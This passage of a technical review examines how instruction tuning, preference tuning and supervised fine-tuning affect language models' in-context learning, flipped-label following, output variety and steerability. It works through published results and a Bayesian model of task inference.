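An overlapping Google team then tried to change how Flan-PaLM used labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) argue that models can often ignore the examples during instruction tuning, because an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" already defines the task, and so do the label words. They removed both the instructions and the meaningful label words.

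The training data came from 22 classification datasets. For each prompt, a program picked between 2 and 10 examples per class, left out the instruction and replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol from a set of about 30,000 whole numbers, combinations of letters and English words. In one prompt, "plum" might stand for a good review and "4071" for a bad one. The symbols changed from prompt to prompt, but each kept its meaning within a prompt, so the model could learn the rule from the examples.

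This training was short, at 4,000 steps for the smaller models and 1,000 for the largest. The team tested the models on 11 datasets that neither symbol tuning nor the earlier instruction tuning had used, with four examples per class and symbols absent from the training set. The flipped-label test used the six datasets with two classes. The team also flipped the labels of the test items, so in this table a high score with flipped labels means the model followed the examples.

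| Setting | Chance | 8 billion weights | 62 billion weights | 540 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels and instruction: Flan-PaLM | 42.4 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| The same, after symbol tuning | 42.4 | 57.6 | 75.5 | 84.4 |
| Arbitrary labels, no instruction: Flan-PaLM | 42.4 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 58.1 |
| The same, after symbol tuning | 42.4 | 52.8 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Flipped labels: Flan-PaLM | 50 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
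| The same, after more instruction tuning | 50 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| The same, after symbol tuning | 50 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.7 |

Symbol tuning improved performance with arbitrary labels at every model size. It also helped with problems quite unlike any in the training data. In one set, the model had to work out from four examples how to transform a list of numbers, for instance by removing the last one. The average score rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the 62-billion-weight model and 3.6 for the largest. This is better evidence of improved task learning than another classification result would be.

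The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels, yet training on it raised scores on tests with flipped labels by 26 to 34 points. The same number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning changed those scores very little, so the improvement came from the symbol-tuning data and not just from longer training.

Wei, Hou and colleagues say that symbol tuning restored an ability that instruction tuning had removed. The symbol-tuned models did at least as well on average as the original PaLM models, but their scores were only slightly above chance. They clearly followed the flipped labels on three of the six datasets, while on others the labels' usual meanings still strongly influenced their answers. Four of the six datasets had only 50 test items each. The rise from about 24% to about 55% is too large and consistent to be due to sampling error, but the results for single datasets are much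 less certain.

### Which feature of the training data did the damage

A further experiment repeated symbol tuning with only one kind of symbol at a time, which helps to identify what made Flan-PaLM hold on to ordinary meanings. With flipped labels, the smallest model scored 26.5% before symbol tuning, 33.3% after tuning with numbers, 34.3% with combinations of letters and 54.8% with English words. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

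All three versions of the training left out the instructions, changed the labels from prompt to prompt and required the model to use the examples. Practice at learning from examples therefore explains only a small part of the recovery. Only the version with English words also taught the model that a familiar word can be an arbitrary label.

The most likely cause of the damage is therefore that label words in instruction-tuning data always agree with their ordinary meanings. "Positive" is always the label for something positive, so training never penalizes a model for assuming that the next prompt will use the word the same way. The examples in Flan-PaLM's training prompts did not prevent the problem, because their labels agreed with the ordinary meanings too. MetaICL's training had the same feature, and Han and Padó's experiments with shuffled output symbols also support this explanation.

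This inference is not conclusive, because a treatment can reverse a change without acting on its original cause. A direct test would tune two copies of the same base model on the same tasks, one with ordinary labels and the other with the label words reassigned in every prompt. The symbol-tuning experiments all started from instruction-tuned models.

Symbol tuning, which breaks the link between words and their meanings, also lowered the smallest model's score by 6.3 points on prompts with ordinary labels and an instruction. The team suggests that the model had begun to treat all labels as arbitrary, even when their meaning would have helped. The larger models had no such loss, and their scores on two general benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. The training did not help the models use examples when the team assigned a new random symbol to every example, so that the prompts contained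 no rule.

### Tests on newer models

Few researchers have repeated these comparisons on recent models, and nobody seems to have published a flipped-label comparison between a 2026 frontier model and its base version. The closest recent repeat is *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks. The models included the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the accuracy of these two versions, scored against the ordinary labels, on the five two-label tasks with eight examples.

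| Task | Base, correct labels | Base, flipped labels | Post-trained, correct labels | Post-trained, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Long film reviews | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Duplicate questions | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Paraphrase | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

The base model followed the flipped labels more than the post-trained model did on four of the five tasks, as PaLM had. The other three tasks had three or four labels, which Krishna Kumar rotated instead of swapping, and the base model's accuracy was lower on two of them. The difference between base and post-trained models has therefore reappeared in a newer family, but less consistently than in PaLM.

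Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot adopt flipped labels at all, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model. With eight examples in the prompt, the base model in fact gave the flipped label for about 63% of the short film reviews. Its accuracy on them was still dropping steeply, from 66.4% with four examples to 37.4% with eight, so a longer prompt might have had a larger effect.

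Other recent work suggests that following flipped labels no longer requires a very large model. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights could learn flipped labels on some tasks, and their performance rose with the number of examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it needed to take on a persona. Neither paper compares models before and after instruction tuning.

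*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reused the 11 datasets from the symbol-tuning tests. With examples in the prompt and no further training, Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 averaged 82.5%, close to the 82.2% that the 540-billion-weight Flan-PaLM scored with an instruction and ordinary labels. Small models have clearly improved at such tasks, but these scores don't measure whether they have become more likely to follow examples that contradict what they expect.

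### Following the examples or following the request

A model that can learn the flipped rule can still fail the flipped-label test. Krishna Kumar's prompts begin by asking for the sentiment of a review, as POS or NEG, and then contradict that request with eight wrongly labeled examples. The person who wrote the prompt may have made a mistake and may want the ordinary answer, so a model trained to follow instructions has a good reason to give it.

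This explanation is weaker for Flan-PaLM, because that experiment's prompts had no instructions. But the words "positive" and "negative" suggest the ordinary task by themselves, and instruction tuning may have taught the model to treat them almost as a request.

Whether a model should follow odd labels depends on why they are there. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats them as noise that a model should resist. It therefore counts the resulting drop in accuracy as a lack of robustness, whereas another study counts it as successful learning. Its mathematical analysis of simplified models found that the best small model uses only the most important features of its input, while a larger one also uses less important features and is therefore more easily misled by noise. Experiments with Llama base and chat models fitted this account.

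Telling a model that the prompt uses labels in an unusual way can help show whether it can't learn them or just doesn't follow them by default. Kossen and colleagues found that when labels went against models' expectations, performance without extra prompting stopped improving as they added examples. Extra prompting could help, but no prompt they tried got the models to follow such labels fully. For those models, at least, misunderstanding what the user wanted was probably not the whole problem. The same test on a current base model and its post-trained version would be more informative. If explaining the labels in the prompt closed the gap between the two models, post-training would have changed which rule the model applies by default, not whether it can learn the other one.

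All the flipped-label experiments use classification, where a label's opposite is easy to define. A request to write in an unusual style or to imitate one person's opinions can also contradict what a model expects, but it has no single opposite answer that an experiment could count.

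## Preference tuning and the loss of in-context flexibility

Many requests have more than one good answer. Two people may reply differently to the same survey question, and a request for a story could lead to thousands of different stories. Preference tuning makes the answers people like best more probable and the others less probable. Examples in a prompt may then be less effective at getting the model to give one of the less preferred answers.

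### The optimum of preference tuning

In the standard method, a reward r(x, y) scores each answer y to a prompt x. The aim is a high average reward without moving far from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

Σ_y p(y|x) r(x, y) − b Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the reference model's probabilities p_ref and is zero when p equals p_ref. The number b sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

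Since r(x, y) equals b log exp(r(x, y)/b), the two sums combine into one:

−b Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / (p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b))]

The products p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b) do not generally add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z(x), turns them into probabilities. With p*(y|x) for the result, the expression becomes

b log Z(x) − b Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p*(y|x)]

The first term does not depend on p. The second is b times the KL divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore

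p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b)

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that direct preference optimization aims at the same objective.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, the first answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and b is 0.1. The first answer's odds then rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the tuned model gives it 88% of the time and the second 12%. In the usual way of training a reward model, a gap of 0.2 means that people prefer the first answer only about 55% of the time.

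With b = 1, the tuned model would reproduce that 55–45 split, but with b = 0.01 the odds would be about 485 million to one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, and shows that this objective greatly over-represents the majority's preference. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its usual size.

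People can also prefer an answer just because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of the loss of variety in post-trained models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators tend to choose answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are matched for correctness. More data would not remove this bias, since a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce it.

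The formula implies that such a bias concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely under the reference model. If several answers are equally good but the reward contains a bonus of a log p_ref(y|x), the optimum is proportional to p_ref(y|x) raised to the power 1 + a/b. When a equals b, the tuned probabilities are the squares of the reference probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, so three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%.

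The prompt x includes any examples, so they still affect p_ref. If the reward gap stays at 0.2 whatever the examples are, they have to make the second answer 7.4 times as probable as the first under p_ref for the tuned model to give the two equal probability. But if the reward model favors the answer that fits the examples, tuning will strengthen their effect. Under this objective, tuning should therefore reduce flexibility only where the reward does not change appropriately with the prompt.

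### Predicting one person's answers

Sorensen and colleagues built the Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources in which favouring one answer too strongly is a handicap. Many ask a model to predict one person's survey answers, ratings or opinions. Others involve random draws from a numerical distribution, or sets of interchangeable texts such as poems in a given form. A prompt describes the task and then lists examples, such as the same person's answers to other questions.

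Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. One is to bring out knowledge or skills the model already has, usually for tasks with a single right answer. The other is to get the model to override its prior expectations and match a new distribution of outputs, an ability they call in-context steerability. For example, a model predicting a stranger's opinions should start with many possibilities open and narrow them down as it sees more of that person's answers. This is harder than learning a rule from examples because the model also has to be right about how uncertain it is.

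The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a low score. They reported 76 comparisons on tasks with a limited set of answers. The post-trained model was significantly less accurate in 35 and significantly more accurate in 7, and 33 showed no significant difference, although these counts add up to 75. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning trains models to do.

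The same procedure gave a different result on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill. Out of 24 comparisons, accuracy rose in 8, fell in 2 and did not change significantly in 13. Post-training had therefore not made the models generally worse at handling prompts with examples.

### Confidence and the best guess

Loss rose much more consistently than accuracy fell. On the tasks with a limited set of answers, loss was higher after post-training in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, though Llama's results were mixed. On the tasks with free-text answers, loss was higher in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower in two.

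One task uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The prompt contains up to 21 of one person's answers, and the model predicts another. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and the share it gets right.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Loss, base | Loss, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
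|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

After post-training, Gemma's best guess was almost as accurate as before, but the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% (a loss of 1.50) to less than 2% (a loss of 4.10). Overconfidence can rise even where accuracy improves. When Gemma predicted people's preferences between chatbot replies, post-training raised its accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6%, but also raised its loss from 1.62 to 4.94.

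Loss can be higher even when the model learned just as much from the examples. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, for example by squaring and rescaling them, loss could rise a great deal while the model's best guesses all stayed the same. Sharpening probably accounts for much of the change in Gemma and Qwen.

It cannot explain the 35 cases in which accuracy fell, because the model's best guess must have changed in those cases. Post-training may have given the models a preference for certain answers that the examples were too weak to overcome. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar, and also mention too much training on tasks with one right answer as a possible cause. Their scores average over prompts with different numbers of examples, so they do not show whether post-trained models improve more slowly with each example or only start out worse.

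Llama's much smaller changes in loss and calibration suggest that the damage depends on how a developer does the post-training.

### Spectrum Tuning

To improve steerability, Sorensen and colleagues used a method they call Spectrum Tuning. They fine-tuned the three base models on part of Spectrum Suite and tested them on tasks from other sources. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. The training loss includes every output in the sequence but excludes the description and the inputs.

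The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. On later outputs, it practices adjusting those probabilities to the examples it has already seen. A program leaves out the description 20% of the time, and the first output then does not count towards the loss. The model sees the data only once, which makes it less likely to memorize particular outputs.

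On new multiple-choice tasks, models trained with Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, but their accuracy was higher in only 3, lower in 2 and about the same in 10. On free-text tasks, loss was mostly unchanged. Spectrum Tuning therefore kept the base models' flexibility and mainly improved the probabilities given to possible answers. It did not make the models much better at working out a person's views.

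Sorensen and colleagues then varied the training to see which parts mattered. The table averages over the three model families. The first column of results gives loss, relative to ordinary Spectrum Tuning, on multiple-choice tasks with examples in the prompt. The second gives how far the models' probabilities are from a target distribution, such as the answers of a population, when the prompt has no examples. The last two give the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as inventing data of a given kind.

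| Model | Relative loss | Distance from target | Distinct valid answers, description only | The same, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Post-trained | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Loss on first output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Loss on last output only | 1.02 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| Loss on all text | 1.01 | 0.075 | 33.0 | 47.1 |
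| Spectrum Tuning after post-training | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

Training on only the last output, as in MetaICL, hardly affected loss when the prompt had examples, but when the prompt had only a description, it cut the number of distinct valid answers from 36.7 to 17.1. The drop is to be expected, because the last output nearly always follows several examples, so the model gets little practice at working from a description alone. Training on only the first output did as well as the full method when the prompt had no examples and somewhat worse when it did.

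The choice of data mattered too. Sorensen and colleagues trained one version on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite and another on the same number from ordinary tasks with one right answer. With only a description in the prompt, the Spectrum Suite version gave 21.8 distinct valid answers and the other gave 12.7. Laying out the training data as a series of examples was not enough to produce varied outputs.

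The last row of the table shows models that received Spectrum Tuning after post-training. Their relative loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, below the base models' 1.19, and variety recovered almost completely. This took only 38,800 training sequences, and the test tasks came from sources the models had not trained on, so post-training had probably left most of the underlying ability in place. However, Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard tests of ability.

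### Patterns in long prompts

Spectrum Suite's prompts in these tests were at most 1,024 tokens long. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested much longer ones, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six of their 12 datasets require a model to infer a pattern from many observations:

- predicting the moves of simulated rock-paper-scissors players, each with a different strategy
- predicting a top chess player's next move in a new position, after seeing many of that player's games
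- ranking papers as a simulated conference chair would, given the chair's earlier rankings
- predicting market movements from unnamed numerical features
- predicting market movements from social media posts
- forecasting world events from news articles and questions whose outcomes are already known

The pattern differs from one test item to the next, so a model has to find it in the prompt. The other six datasets test state tracking, such as following a ball as someone swaps the cups above it.

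Some strong models improved with a moderate number of observations, but most got worse as the number grew further, even though more observations should make a pattern easier to learn. Even the best commercial models often did little better than simple baselines at learning patterns, particularly in forecasting.

Yen and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The gaps were largest for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, whose post-trained versions are thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering. These did up to one standard deviation worse than their base versions. The post-trained versions of Gemma 4 and Kimi Linear did slightly worse than the base models on shorter inputs, but about as well at 128,000 tokens.

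The comparison averages over all the datasets, including those on state tracking, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for pattern learning alone. The gap closed in two families, but their post-trained models didn't necessarily get better at using long prompts. Most models did worse as prompts got longer, and two models that both do badly will have similar scores.

Some of the thinking models' failures occurred because they ran out of tokens before answering. Yen and colleagues allowed them 16,000 tokens beyond the length of the answer, and the Qwen models in particular often used these up. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens helped in some cases, but raising it to 32,000 brought no further gain, so the limit explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. A model that works through thousands of swaps one at a time might need far more than 32,000 tokens, but that applies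 more to state tracking than to pattern learning.

Another failure looks more like poor learning from examples. Given a long list of market data, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B found that the target in two examples was the last number in the input. It treated this as a general rule and ignored the remaining examples. A base model answers immediately, so it cannot reason its way into such a shortcut.

### Which stage reduces variety

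Spectrum Suite and LEAPS compare base models with finished ones, which have also had supervised tuning, preference tuning and often further reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show that preference tuning caused the loss of flexibility. Other researchers have tested models after each stage, but most measured how much a model's answers to one prompt vary rather than its in-context flexibility.

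Early work linked preference tuning to a loss of variety in model output. A 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Some recent work supports this link. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which supervised tuning preserved variety but direct preference optimization reduced it. After tuning, all the answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test.

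Karouzos and colleagues traced the change through the released versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values, and measured variety by how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Series | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
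|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think models, which reason before answering, lost most of the base model's variety in supervised tuning and changed little afterwards. That stage trained them on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. The Instruct models had more varied training data. Their supervised tuning started from the Think model and restored some of the variety that model had lost, but preference tuning then removed much of what had been restored.

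Preference tuning therefore removed little more variety where most of it had already been lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines where the loss occurs. The two series also differed in their preference data and starting points, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the supervised data. It still rules out preference tuning as the only cause.

Supervised tuning can narrow a model's answers because, if each prompt in the training data has a single target answer, the model minimises its loss by giving that answer a probability of 1. The model would learn to spread probability over several answers only if the data included different answers to similar prompts.

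Other comparisons also give conflicting results about which tuning stage reduces variety more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the model with 7 billion weights, supervised tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion weights, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised tuning.

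An earlier paper by Karouzos's team, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), shows how much the effect of preference tuning can depend on the supervised tuning before it. The team trained Llama 3.1 to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Variety in meaning was 0.46 after supervised tuning, then fell to 0.24 with direct preference optimization and 0.21 with a standard form of reinforcement learning. When the supervised stage used news articles instead, variety was 0.30 before preference tuning and 0.30 or 0.31 after either method.

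Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because a base model's answers may differ mainly in their mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tested for this on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among correct answers only. In one programming test, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so post-training had mostly removed errors. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and in a test of following detailed instructions, 83% did.

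Stories and opinions have no such check. On story prompts, the finished models lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet a model acting as judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished models are clearly better for someone who wants one good story, but worse for someone who wants twenty different ones.

Reinforcement learning does not have to reduce variety this much. Six other versions of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, and kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model.

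### Variety and learning from examples

A model whose outputs become less varied has not necessarily become worse at learning from its prompt. Suppose a prompt gives ten of a person's survey answers, and the model predicts the eleventh correctly on each of 16 attempts. Its predictions don't vary, but it may have learned a good deal from the examples. Another model might give 16 different predictions without using the examples at all.

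A model can also describe possibilities that it hardly ever produces. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models choosing among equally likely options gave the same one in more than 94% of attempts, although such models can describe the right distribution in words. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues propose using this ability by asking the model to write out a probability distribution over answers, which recovers some of the variety without further training.

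There is much less evidence on how each stage affects the use of prompts, and it does not suggest that preference tuning is the main problem. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with five examples in the prompt. The base model scored 65.0%. Three versions with different supervised training data scored between 62.9% and 63.9%, and preference tuning then changed their scores by −0.8, +0.4 and −1.3 points. An older study of larger models, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), also found that preference tuning made little difference to scores on mathematics and reasoning tests with examples, though performance on a multilingual test dropped significantly.

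These tests measure existing knowledge and skills, on which Sorensen and colleagues also found little damage. They are not evidence that a model would predict a stranger's opinions as well as before.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether models can recall information given only in the prompt. The base version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights failed 194 of 400 times. Failures fell to 58 after supervised tuning, 49 after preference tuning and 48 after reinforcement learning, so preference tuning did not harm recall in this model. In a separate model trained only by reinforcement learning on programming, accuracy on a harder version of the task fell from 59% to 51%.

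Supervised tuning alone can also do serious damage. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that use components needing less computation in place of most attention layers. They fine-tuned these models on written-out mathematical reasoning, with no preference tuning. One model's success rate at finding a fact in a 256,000-token prompt fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. The researchers traced the problem to the weights that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Restoring only those weights to their old values recovered much of the ability and kept most of the gain in reasoning.

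Recall is easier than learning a pattern because the answer is in the prompt. The open models in LEAPS scored above 90% on recall but did little or no better than simple baselines on pattern learning. A more informative test would be to run Spectrum Suite on each released version of Olmo 3 and plot loss and accuracy against the number of examples. If preference tuning causes the loss of steerability, the curves should get worse mainly at that stage.

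*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) measured learning from examples after each kind of tuning in a very small controlled experiment, using a small model trained on artificial text from several known sources. The researchers tuned the model to favour some kinds of text, either with supervised examples or with direct preference optimization. Preference optimization disturbed the model's knowledge of all the sources, even the favoured one, and changed the shape of the curve relating performance to the number of examples. Supervised tuning affected less of what the model knew. This suggests that preference tuning can alter in-context learning itself, although a model trained on so little may be easier to disrupt than a large one.

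### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of training method and strength directly, using prompts that contained instructions instead of examples. They asked about everyday decisions on which people's values differ, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural values. They trained separate copies of a model towards each end and tested them on new questions.

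In the steering test, the prompt describes one side and tells the model to answer accordingly. The model passes a question only if it can follow instructions for each side. In the recognition test, the model only has to say which answer fits a described side. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over 12 training runs.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows instructions for both sides | Recognises both sides |
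|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided supervised tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Supervised tuning alone was therefore enough to destroy steerability on these questions, including in areas of life that the training had not covered. Preference tuning could do similar damage. Dierking and colleagues applied direct preference optimization to GPT-4.1 mini, an already post-trained model, and varied b, which sets the penalty for leaving the reference model. The share of questions on which the model could follow both sides fell below 25% with b = 0.05 but stayed above 80% with b = 2. In both cases, the model chose the trained side by default almost every time. A model can therefore have a strong default and remain flexible, at least when the penalty is large.

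They also trained Llama by reinforcement learning on preferences from simulated groups of raters who disagreed. Under the strongest pressure, a 75–25 split among the raters produced almost the same default as unanimous raters, with the model choosing the majority's side 93% of the time. With a 55–45 split, it chose the majority's side 70% of the time. The formula for the optimum predicts this exaggeration of small majorities.

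The losses were smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge rated how well Llama's answers followed an instruction to take the side its training opposed, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after supervised tuning. A model that picked the wrong option on nearly every multiple-choice question could still argue for the right one on average, so the 0.9% figure overstates how much it had lost.

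The free-text results for reinforcement learning are also hard to explain with a simple account based on b. Steerability fell with longer training, but the runs with the largest penalties ended up the least steerable. However, some of the models from those runs also gave little probability to any of the permitted answers.

This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training mixes several aims, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about released models. The recovery is more informative. Training only on recognition restored the model's ability to follow both sides, while mostly preserving its trained default. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may have helped. But the ability also recovered in free-text answers, counting only well-formed ones, even though the extra training used only multiple-choice questions.

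## What fine-tuning could change in a model that infers its task

After one-sided tuning, Dierking and colleagues' models almost never followed instructions for the other side, but some further training restored the ability. The tuning apparently made the other side's answers improbable without removing them. A simple mathematical model of in-context learning makes the difference between an improbable answer and a removed one precise, and separates several changes that could each make an answer harder to get from a prompt.

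### Inference over tasks

Suppose a model behaves as though it has a collection of possible tasks and uses the prompt to work out which one it faces. Each task t gives a probability p(y|x, t) to every answer y for an input x. Given a set of examples D, the model averages over the tasks:

p(y|x, D) = Σ_t p(y|x, t) p(t|D)

Here p(t|D) is the probability of task t in light of the examples. By Bayes' rule,

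p(t|D) ∝ p(t) × p(y_1|x_1, t) × ... × p(y_n|x_n, t)

The first factor, p(t), is the prior over tasks. The others measure how well task t predicts the labels in the examples. A task with a low prior can still become the most probable if it predicts the labels much better than the other tasks do.

The formula describes behaviour, so it does not require the weights to contain a list of tasks. Task recognition is the case where the only candidates are a few familiar tasks, and task learning is the same process with a range of candidates so broad that it includes rules no training text used. Instructions and the new input can also affect which task seems likely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which the query makes some domains, such as nutrition or mathematics, more probable than others.

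In this model, fine-tuning could change:

- which tasks have any probability at all
- how probable each task is before the examples
- how strongly each example counts
- how sharply the model favours its top answer

We can model the third of these by raising all the factors that come from the examples to a power K. With K = 1 the formula is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with K = ½ two examples have the effect that one has at K = 1. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* includes such an exponent because examples differ in how informative they are. Sharper answers correspond to raising the final probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them. Fine-tuning can also change p(y|x, t), the model's skill at a given task, and that is usually its purpose.

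### How many examples it takes

Suppose a prompt with flipped labels has only two possible readings, the ordinary one and the flipped one. Each reading gives its own label a probability of 90% and the opposite label 10%, so every flipped example multiplies the odds of the flipped reading by 9. If those odds start at 1 to 99, they are 9 to 99 after one example, 81 to 99 after two and 729 to 99 after three, so the flipped reading becomes the more likely one at the third example. If they start at 1 to 1,000,000, the flipped reading is still less likely after six examples (531,441 to 1,000,000) and becomes more likely at the seventh. If they start at zero, no number of examples can raise them.

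The table shows the probability that the model gives the flipped label to a new review.

| Flipped examples | Odds 1 to 99 | Odds 1 to 99, K = ½ | Odds 1 to 1,000,000 | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 90% | 80% | 38% | 10% |
| 7 | 90% | 87% | 76% | 10% |
| 8 | 90% | 89% | 88% | 10% |

Logarithms make the pattern clearer. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds is

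log(starting odds) + K × n × log 9

The prior sets where this line starts, and K sets its slope. A lower prior therefore means the model needs a fixed number of extra examples. A lower K multiplies the number needed, so the increase is larger when the examples have to move the model further.

Suppose tuning adds a fixed bonus of 2 natural-log units to the ordinary reading, as in the earlier preference-tuning example, where a reward gap of 0.2 with b = 0.1 multiplied the odds by about 7.4. Each flipped example shifts the log odds toward the flipped reading by log 9, or about 2.2 units, so offsetting the bonus takes about 0.9 of an example. If the flipped reading starts at odds of 1 to 99, the third example now leaves the two readings almost level, and the fourth makes the flipped reading more likely. With b = 0.01, the same reward gap would add 20 units, which would take about nine examples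 to offset.

A bonus for the ordinary *answer* works differently, because more examples cannot always overcome it. Once the examples have made the flipped reading practically certain, the odds of the flipped label are 9 to 1, and further examples cannot raise them. A bonus of 2 units for the ordinary answer cuts these odds to about 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 55%. If the bonus is larger than 2.2 units, the ordinary answer remains more likely however long the prompt is. The reward in preference tuning scores answers, so preference tuning is closer to this kind of bonus if the reward does not depend on the examples.

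### Why the preference optimum never reaches zero

Preference tuning can put an answer at a permanent disadvantage without ruling it out. The optimum of preference tuning multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/b), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reward is finite and b is above zero, exp(r/b) is positive, so any answer that was possible before tuning remains possible, although its probability may be tiny.

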